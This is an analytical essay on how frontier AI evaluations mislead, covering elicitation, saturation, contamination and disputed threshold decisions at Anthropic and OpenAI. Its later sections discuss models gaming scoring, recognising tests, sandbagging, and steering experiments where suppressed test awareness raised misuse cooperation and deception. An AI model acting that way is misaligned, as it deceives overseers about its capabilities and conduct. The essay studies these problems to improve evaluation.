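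A higher effort setting doesn't always produce a higher score. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at "max" effort and 62.7% at the "high" setting below it. A tester who used only the top setting, reasonably assuming it would score highest, would have understated what the model could do. Testers need to try several settings to find out which scores highest, and to report which ones they tried.

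Refusal tests have a similar weakness. If testers try to elicit harmful compliance with only crude requests, the model will seem more robust than it would against a determined attacker. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that jailbreak success depends on the number of attempts allowed, the judge and the defences in place, so a success rate without these details is hard to interpret.

A developer can also lower a capability score by leaving the safeguards on. For example, a model that could answer 80% of the questions on a virology test but refuses 30% of them, regardless of difficulty, would score 56%. If the level of concern is 70%, the model falls below it only because it refused questions, and someone who later finds a jailbreak gets a model that scores 80%.

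The problem is worse if the safeguards pass the question to another model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are again one model with two sets of safeguards. According to thezvi, Fable falls back to the older Opus 4.8 when its cyber safeguards require it, so a hacking test on Fable 5.2 would partly measure Opus 4.8. To measure the underlying model, testers need a helpful-only version.

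### Too little time

Testers with little time find fewer problems, which makes the model look safer. In a rough model where a team of experts takes 20 hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour, the team has a 74% chance of finding nothing in 6 hours and a 14% chance of finding nothing in 40 hours. A system card could report that "external experts found no universal jailbreak" after either test, so it should also give the number of hours they spent.

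The results of outside tests lasting several weeks suggest that testing time matters. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and a METR staff member later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Both exercises tested monitoring systems rather than models, but the companies' own staff had presumably already looked for such weaknesses.

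Pre-release testers often have to work with limited evidence. thezvi's impression from METR's account of Mythos 5.2 was that METR doesn't get to run many tests and relies on "what verges on anecdata". METR stated its conclusion with suitable caution, saying that it was uncertain but thought the model was "unlikely" to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. It based this partly on results that Anthropic had reported to it.

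Testers can partly make up for a lack of time by asking the developer questions. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such answers take less work than tests, but their reliability depends on the developer's honesty and knowledge of its own model.

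Developers also run short of time. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 card that it had fixed problems in its evaluations under time pressure and had used the model itself to do so, which is a separate problem. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company concedes in the filing for its stock market listing that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

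### Saturation and leaked answers

Ulurmak and Kurban describe a 2026 analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. Saturation had affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so replacing old tests with new ones helps only modestly.

A benchmark can be saturated at a score well below 100% if the best models all get stuck there, for example because the remaining questions have faulty answer keys. Readers can't identify a saturated test just by looking for scores in the high nineties, so they need the developer to tell them when a test is saturated.

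When a model scores near the maximum on a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer can't use the score to rule the danger out, but a near-perfect refusal rate on an easy test of harmful requests can make the model look safe. Scores near the maximum can also mislead readers when a developer argues that a new model is no more capable than an old one it has already judged acceptable. Both models may score 99% even if the new one is far ahead on harder tests.

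Contamination, where a model has seen the test's answers during training, raises scores. Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 high-school mathematics competition, and Anthropic said that contamination might have inflated the result. On a dangerous-capability test, an inflated score overstates the danger, because the model seems more capable than it is. On a test of good behaviour, contamination can make the model seem safer than it is, because it may have learned the right responses to the test scenarios but not to similar ones.

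A developer that gets an alarming score on a contaminated test may wrongly attribute it to memorisation. The remedy is to keep some questions private. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on the public questions for ARC-AGI-1, the easier of the two ARC puzzle sets it reported, but ARC Prize scored the model on questions it doesn't publish.

### No human baseline

Without a human baseline, readers can't tell whether a model that scores 60% on a test of laboratory knowledge is more useful than most experts or worse than a student with a search engine. A low score may look reassuring even when experts score lower on the same test.

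Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 used estimates as an easier substitute for a baseline. Expert teams used the model on difficult projects, and graders then estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce the work without it. The card, as thezvi quotes it, gives an estimate of 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

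These estimates are informative, but people often misjudge how long a task would have taken them. A group that attempted the same projects without the model would have given a firmer answer, though such a baseline is of limited use unless someone has said how large an improvement over it would be too large. The exercise also scored the teams' reports for feasibility, which needed less guesswork, and none scored higher than 3 out of 10. thezvi agreed that the model hadn't reached the next biological threshold, but asked what higher number would have changed the conclusion.

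### When the model cheats

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by finding the expected output and copying it. Testers can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks legitimately, exploits the scoring on 20 and fails 40, its score is 60%, 40% or 50%, respectively.

When a model cheats on a test, no way of scoring the cheating is clearly right. If testers count it as failure, they probably understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. If they count it as success, they credit the model with work it didn't do. METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it scored the cheating, and called none of them robust. A reader who saw only the lowest estimate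 would have had no reason to suspect that the others existed.

### The Opus 4.6 conclusions

Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in three areas of its assessment of Opus 4.6, and they affected its conclusions very differently.

Anthropic said that the model had saturated all of its current cybersecurity tests, although it scored 66% on its first attempt at one of them, CyberGym. Internal testing had also shown abilities that these tests didn't capture, including some that Anthropic had expected to appear later. The scores therefore understate the model's abilities, and Anthropic responded by investing in harder tests and better monitoring for misuse. Its policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so Anthropic could not have used the scores to conclude that the model was below one.

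In biology, Anthropic did have a threshold to rule out, CBRN-4, and it wrote that the rule-out was "less clear" than it would like. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on automated biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful, and participants using it made slightly more critical errors. The new model may really have been worse at helping people, or the trial may not have been able to rank two similar models reliably.

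A bigger trial would settle that, but it wouldn't resolve the doubt Anthropic considered more basic. The company said it had a limited understanding of who might build such weapons, which abilities they lack and how a test score translates into real risk, partly because it can't get access to the relevant information. Without that understanding, even a very precise measurement of how much a model helps wouldn't show how much help is too much.

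The decision to rule out AI R&D-4, the threshold for automated AI research, relied on the survey of 16 employees. None of them answered "yes", but up to 17% of similar staff could still hold the opposite view (exact 95% upper bound). A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still collect opinions about what a model could do rather than observations of it doing the work.

METR made a related criticism of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered the same model. It thought the results provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk" because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could replace researchers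 entirely. With only the report's original evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. In the months after the release, its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. Anthropic was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6, but its evidence didn't establish this, and readers in February didn't have the later evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including the survey and internal tests, so most readers couldn't have checked the reasoning either.

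### Treating a threshold as reached

When tests can't rule out a danger, a developer can apply the safeguards anyway. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its users. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High capability. As a precaution, it still treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards.

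The earlier arithmetic shows when this makes sense. Let $q$ be the chance that the model is dangerous after testing, $C$ the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards (counting only harm that they would prevent), and $S$ the cost of the safeguards. Precaution is worthwhile if

$$qC > S.$$

After the weak test, with $q$ at about 14%, the safeguards are worth having if the harm is more than about 7 times the burden they impose. After the strong test, the harm would have to be 77 times that burden. The harm from biological weapons could be far greater than that, in which case the safeguards are worth having even after the strong test. For lesser harms, a better test could let a developer avoid imposing filters on users who don't need them.

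Because of those filters, a biology student who asks an innocent question may get a refusal, and a security researcher may lose access to a useful tool. A developer that has already classified a model as High also has less reason to find out how far above the threshold it is. The approach is much harder to apply at the top of the scale. A developer can add a filter as a precaution fairly easily, but if the next threshold would require it to stop a release or a training run, it has a strong commercial reason to insist on proof that the model has crossed that threshold.

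Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but largely did what the threshold required. Its policy required security at the company's third safety level, and a written case that identifies the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how Anthropic has reduced them. The company already had that level of security in place, and had promised to write a sabotage risk report to the AI R&D-4 standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. If the 16 employees were wrong, the consequences for the safeguards were therefore small.

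Nothing similar protected the biological rule-out, although Anthropic considered that one uncertain too.

### Had AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

By late 2026, Anthropic had a newer policy under which a threshold on automated research could apply if AI doubled the company's rate of progress, as well as if a model could replace a junior researcher. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, in its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company kept this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

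Because those tests were saturated, the rate of progress became the main evidence. Anthropic tracks it with AECI, its version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one number. A faster rise in AECI means Anthropic's models are improving faster, but doesn't by itself show why.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR then examined the question with unusual access, reviewing internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. In its 5 November report, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider because the confidence interval can't account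 for flaws in the index itself.

METR also said those flaws could make the estimate too high or too low. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds things up further. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

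Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls on the company's chat system. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. For example, if AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half consists of waiting for experiments, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Anyone who discounts these polls because they are too alarming should be equally wary of the February survey, whose results were reassuring.

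Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's report. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in the system card that it believes Mythos 5.2, when used by its own staff, "does not accelerate our aggregate AI R&D progress" twofold. He contrasts this with a point estimate of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and a check in which 32 of 100 refits of the trend gave 2 or more. He calls the estimate "their" estimate, which could mean Anthropic's or METR's, but it is probably Anthropic's because METR published a different interval for its 1.9.

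thezvi's objection is simple: if the threshold is 2 and the interval reaches 2.28, Anthropic can't rule out that it has crossed it. As a criticism of a rule-out that is correct. If about a third of the refits reach the threshold, "probably not" is a fair summary and "does not" is too strong.

In Anthropic's defence, the card's claim was about the effect of using AI, while the index measures progress from every cause. METR put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies to the estimate of 1.88, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.70 times the old rate, and the top of the interval would fall from 2.28 to 2.02. On these assumptions the card's conclusion looks quite likely. But the top of METR's wider interval would still be 2.44 with the same share, and the 80% is little more than an informed guess, so this defence doesn't establish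 the conclusion.

It is also disputed which model the numbers apply to. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one, and thezvi thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to stay under the threshold. He offered no direct evidence of this motive, and models often lose some ability in late training for ordinary reasons. Anthropic could address the suspicion by explaining what changed between the two versions.

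The bigger problem is that the card's finding addressed only part of the policy's threshold, which applies where Anthropic would "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. An estimate for the current model bears on what Anthropic has observed, but even a perfect measurement of 1.88 would not settle what it should expect. The trend suggested that the speed-up would keep growing. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 in September had put it at 1.5 or more, and the later estimates were 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and then 1.88. The Mythos 5.2 card also described recent progress as a change of slope, where Anthropic had earlier reported a one-time jump. Unlike a one-time jump, a steeper slope keeps adding to the models' capabilities for as long as it lasts.

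The day after the release, Anthropic amended the filing for its stock market listing. In the passage that thezvi quotes, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company might soon reach the threshold, although the quoted passage says Anthropic had already determined that it had. The article also reported that Anthropic hadn't identified any current model as exceeding the threshold, which agrees with the filing.

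The card and the filing don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic could believe that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled its pace and also that its successors would. But a reader of the card alone would reasonably have concluded that the company was still below its threshold, and a day later it was not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had already said, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

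Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, its responsible scaling officer, had replied to METR on 5 November that AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement promising a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. The card could likewise have stated that the best estimate was just under 2, that the data couldn't exclude a higher value, and that a decision based on expected progress was still to come.

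### What to say about a weak test

For each weak test, a developer should state the defect, the direction in which it probably biases the result, and whether the decision would survive a worse result. The first two let readers adjust the score, and the third tells them how much the adjustment matters. Applied to the cases above, the statements might look like this:

| Test | Main defect | Likely direction | Would the decision survive a worse result? |
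|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, hacking tasks | Saturation | Understates ability | Yes, because the policy had no formal cyber threshold |
| Opus 4.6, biology trial with experts | Unclear link between the result and real-world risk | Unknown | No, because CBRN-4 would have required stronger safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, staff survey on AI research | 16 opinions in place of a measurement | Unknown | Largely, because Anthropic was already doing most of what AI R&D-4 required |
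| ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence either way | Unknown | Yes, up to the next threshold, because OpenAI had already applied the High safeguards |
| Mythos 5.2, pace of research | Interval includes the threshold | Overstates AI's effect if other causes contributed; too low if automation spreads | No, because a slightly higher estimate would have crossed the threshold |

Developers might worry that such statements will be used against them, because a company that admits to five weak tests looks worse than one that admits to none, even if the second company's tests are weaker. Critics can reduce this problem, as they can with untested properties, by being more suspicious of companies that report no weak tests. Anthropic's candour about Opus 4.6 let outsiders judge how much its conclusions depended on each test.

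Caveats can also become boilerplate. Any developer can write "results may underestimate true capability" under every table, and readers will soon skip it. Developers can't rely on a stock phrase as easily if they have to name the worse result that would have changed their decision. thezvi asked for this in both biology and cybersecurity after reading the Mythos 5.2 card. If no score would have changed the decision to release, the developer should say so, since the test then played no part in it.

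## Tests that the model may have recognised or deliberately failed

A test with enough trials, a strong scaffold and a human baseline can still mislead readers, because the model may behave differently once it recognises the test. Test scenarios are often contrived. For example, a model trained on many texts about AI safety research may recognise a test when it is given a series of emails containing everything it needs to blackmail someone.

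Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Anthropic worries about sandbagging mostly in its tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model showed it could help build weapons of mass destruction, the result could trigger new safeguards that limit the model's actions, so a model with aims of its own would have a reason to score low.

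A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. It can also score low because it refuses, misreads the instructions or doesn't know the answer, so a low score is not evidence of sandbagging. To show sandbagging, testers need evidence that the model had the ability and held back on purpose.

Both problems usually make a model look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test may refuse a harmful request it would fulfil for a real user, and a sandbagging model may score below a capability threshold it could exceed.

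### Counting stated suspicions

The easiest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to search transcripts for remarks about being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model, which Anthropic released in September 2025, called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. For example, when an automated auditor tried to get the model to agree blindly with the auditor's politics, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Anthropic found that the model generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test.

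A count of such remarks misses any awareness that the model doesn't mention. If the model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs, and mentions it in a share $s$ of those, the count gives

$$v = a \times s.$$

If a model recognises 60% of tests and says so in half of those, it states awareness in 30% of all tests. If its successor recognises 80% but says so in only 15% of those, the stated rate falls to 12% even though awareness has risen. A rise in the stated rate is also ambiguous, because the newer model may mention recognising tests more often without recognising more of them.

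Developers also count different things, so OpenAI's rates and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model could do this on an ordinary coding task that it knows has a grader, without suspecting a safety test.

Transcripts are becoming less useful for this purpose. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor for misbehaviour, including sandbagging, than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

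### Reading the model's internal representations

Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Transformer reported that Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger over the course of training and became active when the model read the blackmail emails. Anthropic made a similar comparison of snapshots of Opus 4.6 and found no particularly concerning patterns.

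An active representation of a concept doesn't show that the concept affected the model's behaviour. For example, a model summarising a spy novel presumably has active representations of deception without deceiving anyone.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried to estimate how often the model recognised a test without saying so. It used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Anthropic picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses in a blackmail test and had the oracle describe the activations at each one. Another Claude model then checked whether the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was reasoning about being in an evaluation. If any of the 50 did, Anthropic counted the response as aware. By this measure, awareness was very common even in responses that never mentioned a test.

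That rule probably overstates awareness. If the oracle wrongly detects awareness at 2% of tokens, and its errors are independent, checking 50 tokens per response will mislabel about 64% ($1-0.98^{50}$) of unaware responses as aware. Running the same procedure on ordinary conversations would show how large this error is. Anthropic also chose the blackmail test partly because it was among its less realistic tests, so the result can't be generalised to the others.

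### Suppressing awareness and repeating the test

Neither of these methods shows whether awareness changes behaviour. For that, researchers can suppress the representations and run the test again.

Anthropic tried to make Opus 4.6 less likely to treat an evaluation as a test. Researchers gave it pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test. In one pair, an AI was either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or simply having a conversation with a user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector, a direction associated with testing. They then pushed the model's activations slightly in the opposite direction while it worked through an evaluation, using about the strongest push that didn't make its output degenerate.

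Pushing activations in any direction might change a model's behaviour, so Anthropic also tried vectors unrelated to testing, such as one representing the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

Anthropic tried four testing vectors in its automated audits, which put the model through many scenarios and score its behaviour. The vector from the pair described above reduced stated awareness and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a business's standing instructions to a model). Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception rose less. The other three vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects on both awareness and behaviour, as one would expect if awareness had been restraining the model.

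With its awareness of being tested suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hadn't suppressed this awareness in the other three models for the comparison. Suppression had also increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 in some cases, so the ranking doesn't show how the models would compare if none of them recognised the tests.

On the remaining evaluations, suppression had little effect. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, flattery and cooperation with deceiving users all stayed near zero.

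Anthropic offered two explanations for the extra cooperation with misuse. The model may be more willing to help real wrongdoers than it appeared in the ordinary tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would probably do the same with real users and the ordinary test results would be roughly right. Measuring how often the model suspects a test during real attempts at misuse would help to decide between these explanations.

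Suppression also didn't remove all of the model's awareness that it was being tested. In the blackmail test, it nearly eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness, though substantially lower, stayed "fairly high" according to the activation oracle. Someone reading only the transcripts would have concluded that the model no longer recognised the test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect the results even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply made Sonnet 4.5's ethical principles more salient to it. Anthropic still called the influence "problematic" and said it couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the model's low deception rates.

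### Comparing tests with real use

Testers can compare an unaltered model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew on reports from its staff and on an external pilot whose users had opted in. If a model deleted files without permission in 2% of real coding sessions but never in similar tests, one possible reason would be that it recognised the tests.

A model might also recognise a test because real sessions are longer and messier. Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from real sessions, but pilot users seldom make the requests that matter most for safety. For a dangerous capability such as helping with a biological weapon, developers shouldn't have any real use to compare the test with, so they need other ways to check whether a low score is genuine.

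### Looking for sandbagging

Anthropic checked a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or signs that Opus had considered doing any of these. A researcher then reviewed every transcript with a nonzero sandbagging score or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for anything concerning, and found no explicit sandbagging.

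By the rule of three, this suggests that explicit sandbagging occurred in fewer than about 0.3% of such transcripts, if the grader caught every case. If it caught only half, the limit is about 0.6%. Neither figure covers cases where the model gives a worse answer without showing any sign of intent.

Anthropic therefore also looked for falling scores, since a model that learned to sandbag partway through training might do worse on a task than its earlier snapshots had. Scores fell clearly on eight of around 200 tasks. Two were AI research tasks that were close to saturation and prone to cheating, and even the worst snapshot did well on them. Later snapshots scored lower on three CBRN tasks because they refused more. The helpful-only snapshot, which didn't refuse, scored highly on them. Anthropic attributed a fall on one cyber task to a quirk in short contexts.

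The remaining two were CBRN tasks with few refusals, and Anthropic didn't clearly understand why the scores had fallen. A brief investigation suggested that the cause was harmless variation in behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this unexplained result, which few readers would have known to ask about.

A model can also sandbag without its scores falling. If its real ability on a task rises from 50% to 70% during training while it learns to hide the gain, every snapshot will score about 50%. Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by its assessment, although it thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes stating their intentions.

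Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is a more direct check, because a model that holds back when it recognises a test should then score higher. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Opus 4.6, and separately its tendency to refuse, on two sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology knowledge. Neither intervention changed the scores significantly, which is mild evidence against sandbagging. But LAB-Bench isn't one of the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic's policy requires, so a model that sandbagged only when the stakes were high might have answered it honestly.

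A model might also behave well throughout testing and save a rare harmful action for after its release. Anthropic had a test of whether Opus 4.6 could do this, but the test's elicitation was so clearly inadequate that the company doubted the value of the results, and it had no replacement test ready.

### The GPT-6.2 biology results

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The biology results soon led to an argument about sandbagging.

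According to thezvi, scores fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and showed a small net gain on its tests for the Critical level. Taken at face value, these results suggest very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions, and two leading experts judged the new model weak overall at coming up with threats.

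thezvi's "best fit" was that Astra sensed the evaluation and was less inclined to do well, and so was effectively sandbagging "whether or not that was a conscious choice". He also saw signs of possible sandbagging in its answers to SecureBio and in some of the UK AI Security Institute's work. He admitted, though, that he was worried more because of a general concern about sandbagging than because of these scores.

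A model that performs below its ability without intending to isn't sandbagging in the strict sense. It might, for example, become more cautious in anything that looks like a test. Deliberate or not, the low score understates what the model can do, so someone deciding whether to release the model should be equally concerned. The difference matters for what to do next, because a model that strategically hides its abilities could do so in other tests too.

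One piece of evidence for thezvi's reading is that the model improved at harmless science. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claimed new highs on a test of interpreting real biological data and on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, where Astra scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor. Testers should ask why a model would get better at science in general but not at the dangerous parts of biology. But these tests measure different skills, and a model could become much better at running an analysis without learning anything new about pathogens.

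The evaluators could also have disagreed because they used different tasks. SecureBio's tests range from general biology to practical troubleshooting, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, it found strong high-level reasoning and "blind spots on dual-use topics", meaning topics with both beneficial and harmful uses. Such blind spots might come from gaps in the training data rather than from the model hiding what it knows.

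Elicitation and refusals can have even larger effects. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safeguards set a new high score on a hazardous biology task that the version intended for launch refused. A change in refusals alone can lower a score, depending on how the developer counts them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra to get a conservative upper bound on ability. Suppose an older model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, for a score of 68. A newer, equally able model that refuses only five would score 62. If OpenAI used the same method for GPT-6.2, a slight fall in the score could simply mean that the model refused less often.

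Chance could also explain a slight fall. If two models each score about 60% on separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points. The standard error is usually smaller when both models answer the same questions, but a fall of a few points would still be weak evidence. Two expert opinions are also a small sample.

Astra's results in other dangerous areas count against the idea that it hides its abilities generally. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts on an internal test of attacking browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI released publicly that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model trying to avoid new safeguards would also have had good reason to do badly on those tests. It could have sandbagged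 only in biology, but that more specific hypothesis would need separate evidence.

Astra may have sandbagged, but its scores could also reflect chance, refusals or differences between the tasks. Outsiders could check the sandbagging explanation with the evaluators' help. If Astra held back on OpenAI's tests because it recognised them, but did well on Sequitur's, it should have recognised Sequitur's tests less often or had less reason to hold back on them. If it recognised both sets at similar rates, the sandbagging explanation would be weaker.

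OpenAI and Sequitur could also exchange tasks, each keeping its own prompts, tools and rules for refusals. If Sequitur's tasks still showed large gains in OpenAI's setup, the tasks would explain most of the disagreement, but if the gains disappeared, the setup would explain most of it. Repeating the tests while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested would then check directly for sandbagging.

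OpenAI placed the model at High in biology, below Critical. thezvi doubted that it belonged at Critical but wasn't confident. OpenAI has begun to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold, but if this model's scores understate its ability, OpenAI could miss the point at which a later model crosses it.

### What a report should disclose

A statement that a model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" doesn't tell readers how far to adjust its test results. For that they need several numbers. Let $m_a$ be the rate of misbehaviour when the model recognises the test and $m_u$ the rate when it doesn't. If the model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs, the measured rate is

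$$m = a\,m_a + (1-a)\,m_u.$$

Readers mostly want $m_u$, because real users aren't testing the model. If the developer measures awareness and misbehaviour normally ($a_0$ and $m_0$) and again with awareness suppressed ($a_1$ and $m_1$), it can solve for the answer:

$$m_u = m_1 + \frac{a_1}{a_0-a_1}\,(m_1-m_0).$$

If suppression reduces awareness from 90% to 60% and misbehaviour rises from 1% to 2%, the estimated rate for an unaware model is 4%, twice the rate in the suppressed test. If awareness had instead fallen to 10%, the same rise would give an estimate of about 2.1%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a developer reports only the rise in misbehaviour.

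The same problem affects tests that find no misbehaviour. If a model never misbehaves in 300 suppressed runs and is unaware of the test in all of them, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. If it still recognises the test in 60% of the runs, only 120 show how it behaves when unaware, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 2.5%.

For each important test, a system card should report how often the model recognised that it was being tested, how this was measured, and how much that rate and the test result changed when awareness was suppressed. An average across tests can hide a high rate on one of them. If a model always recognises one test and never recognises nine others, its average rate is only 10%, even though the developer may have relied on the recognised test to rule out a dangerous capability.

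This needn't take much space. For the example above, the developer could write: "By reading activations, we found signs of awareness in 90% of runs. Suppression reduced this to 60%, and misbehaviour rose from 1% to 2%." The developer could leave out the details that revealed the test, since later models might learn from them during training.

For capability tests, the developer should report scores instead of misbehaviour rates, along with any unexplained drop in scores from earlier snapshots or models. Anthropic's account of the eight tasks on which scores fell is a good example.

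### Can anyone validate the correction?

A sceptic could object that these numbers only look precise. Nobody knows for certain when a model is unaware of a test, so nobody can check whether suppression shows how it would behave with real users. Suppression may also damage the model in other ways, such as by weakening its ability to recognise harm, which could itself increase misbehaviour. If a capability score stays flat, suppression may have missed whatever the model uses to decide when to underperform on purpose.

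$m_u$ is better treated as an estimate than as a measured fact, because the formula assumes that suppression affects behaviour only through awareness and that the developer has measured awareness correctly. Anthropic's random vectors help to test the first assumption, but they can't rule out every side effect of suppression.

Developers can partly validate the method, though, by testing it on a model whose behaviour they already know. They could train a copy to answer biology questions badly whenever a prompt looks like a test, then give it to a team that doesn't know what they did. If suppression recovers most of the copy's original score, the method works on at least one kind of sandbagging. If it recovers nothing, an unchanged score on the real model is weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Success would be less conclusive than failure, because sandbagging that arose naturally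 might be harder to undo than sandbagging that researchers trained into a model.

Developers can also check the correction after release if the behaviour is common. A company that predicts its model will cooperate with a certain kind of misuse in 4% of attempts can compare that figure with the rate it finds through monitoring. It can't do this for catastrophic misuse, because waiting for enough cases would defeat the purpose of the test.

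Even without full validation, repeating a test when the model is less aware of being tested shows how easily the result changes. If a small reduction in awareness doubles the rate of misbehaviour, the developer shouldn't rely on the original figure, even if the exact correction is unknown. If the rate doesn't change, the developer can be somewhat more confident in it, depending on how much awareness remained.

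Developers that can't make even this check can still tell readers how little a clean result shows. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, on 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

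## Tests that the model under evaluation helped to run, grade or report

A model that only takes a test can affect the result only through its answers. Developers increasingly have models write the test software, grade the answers and summarise the findings as well. Each of these jobs gives a model another way to make the result wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose.

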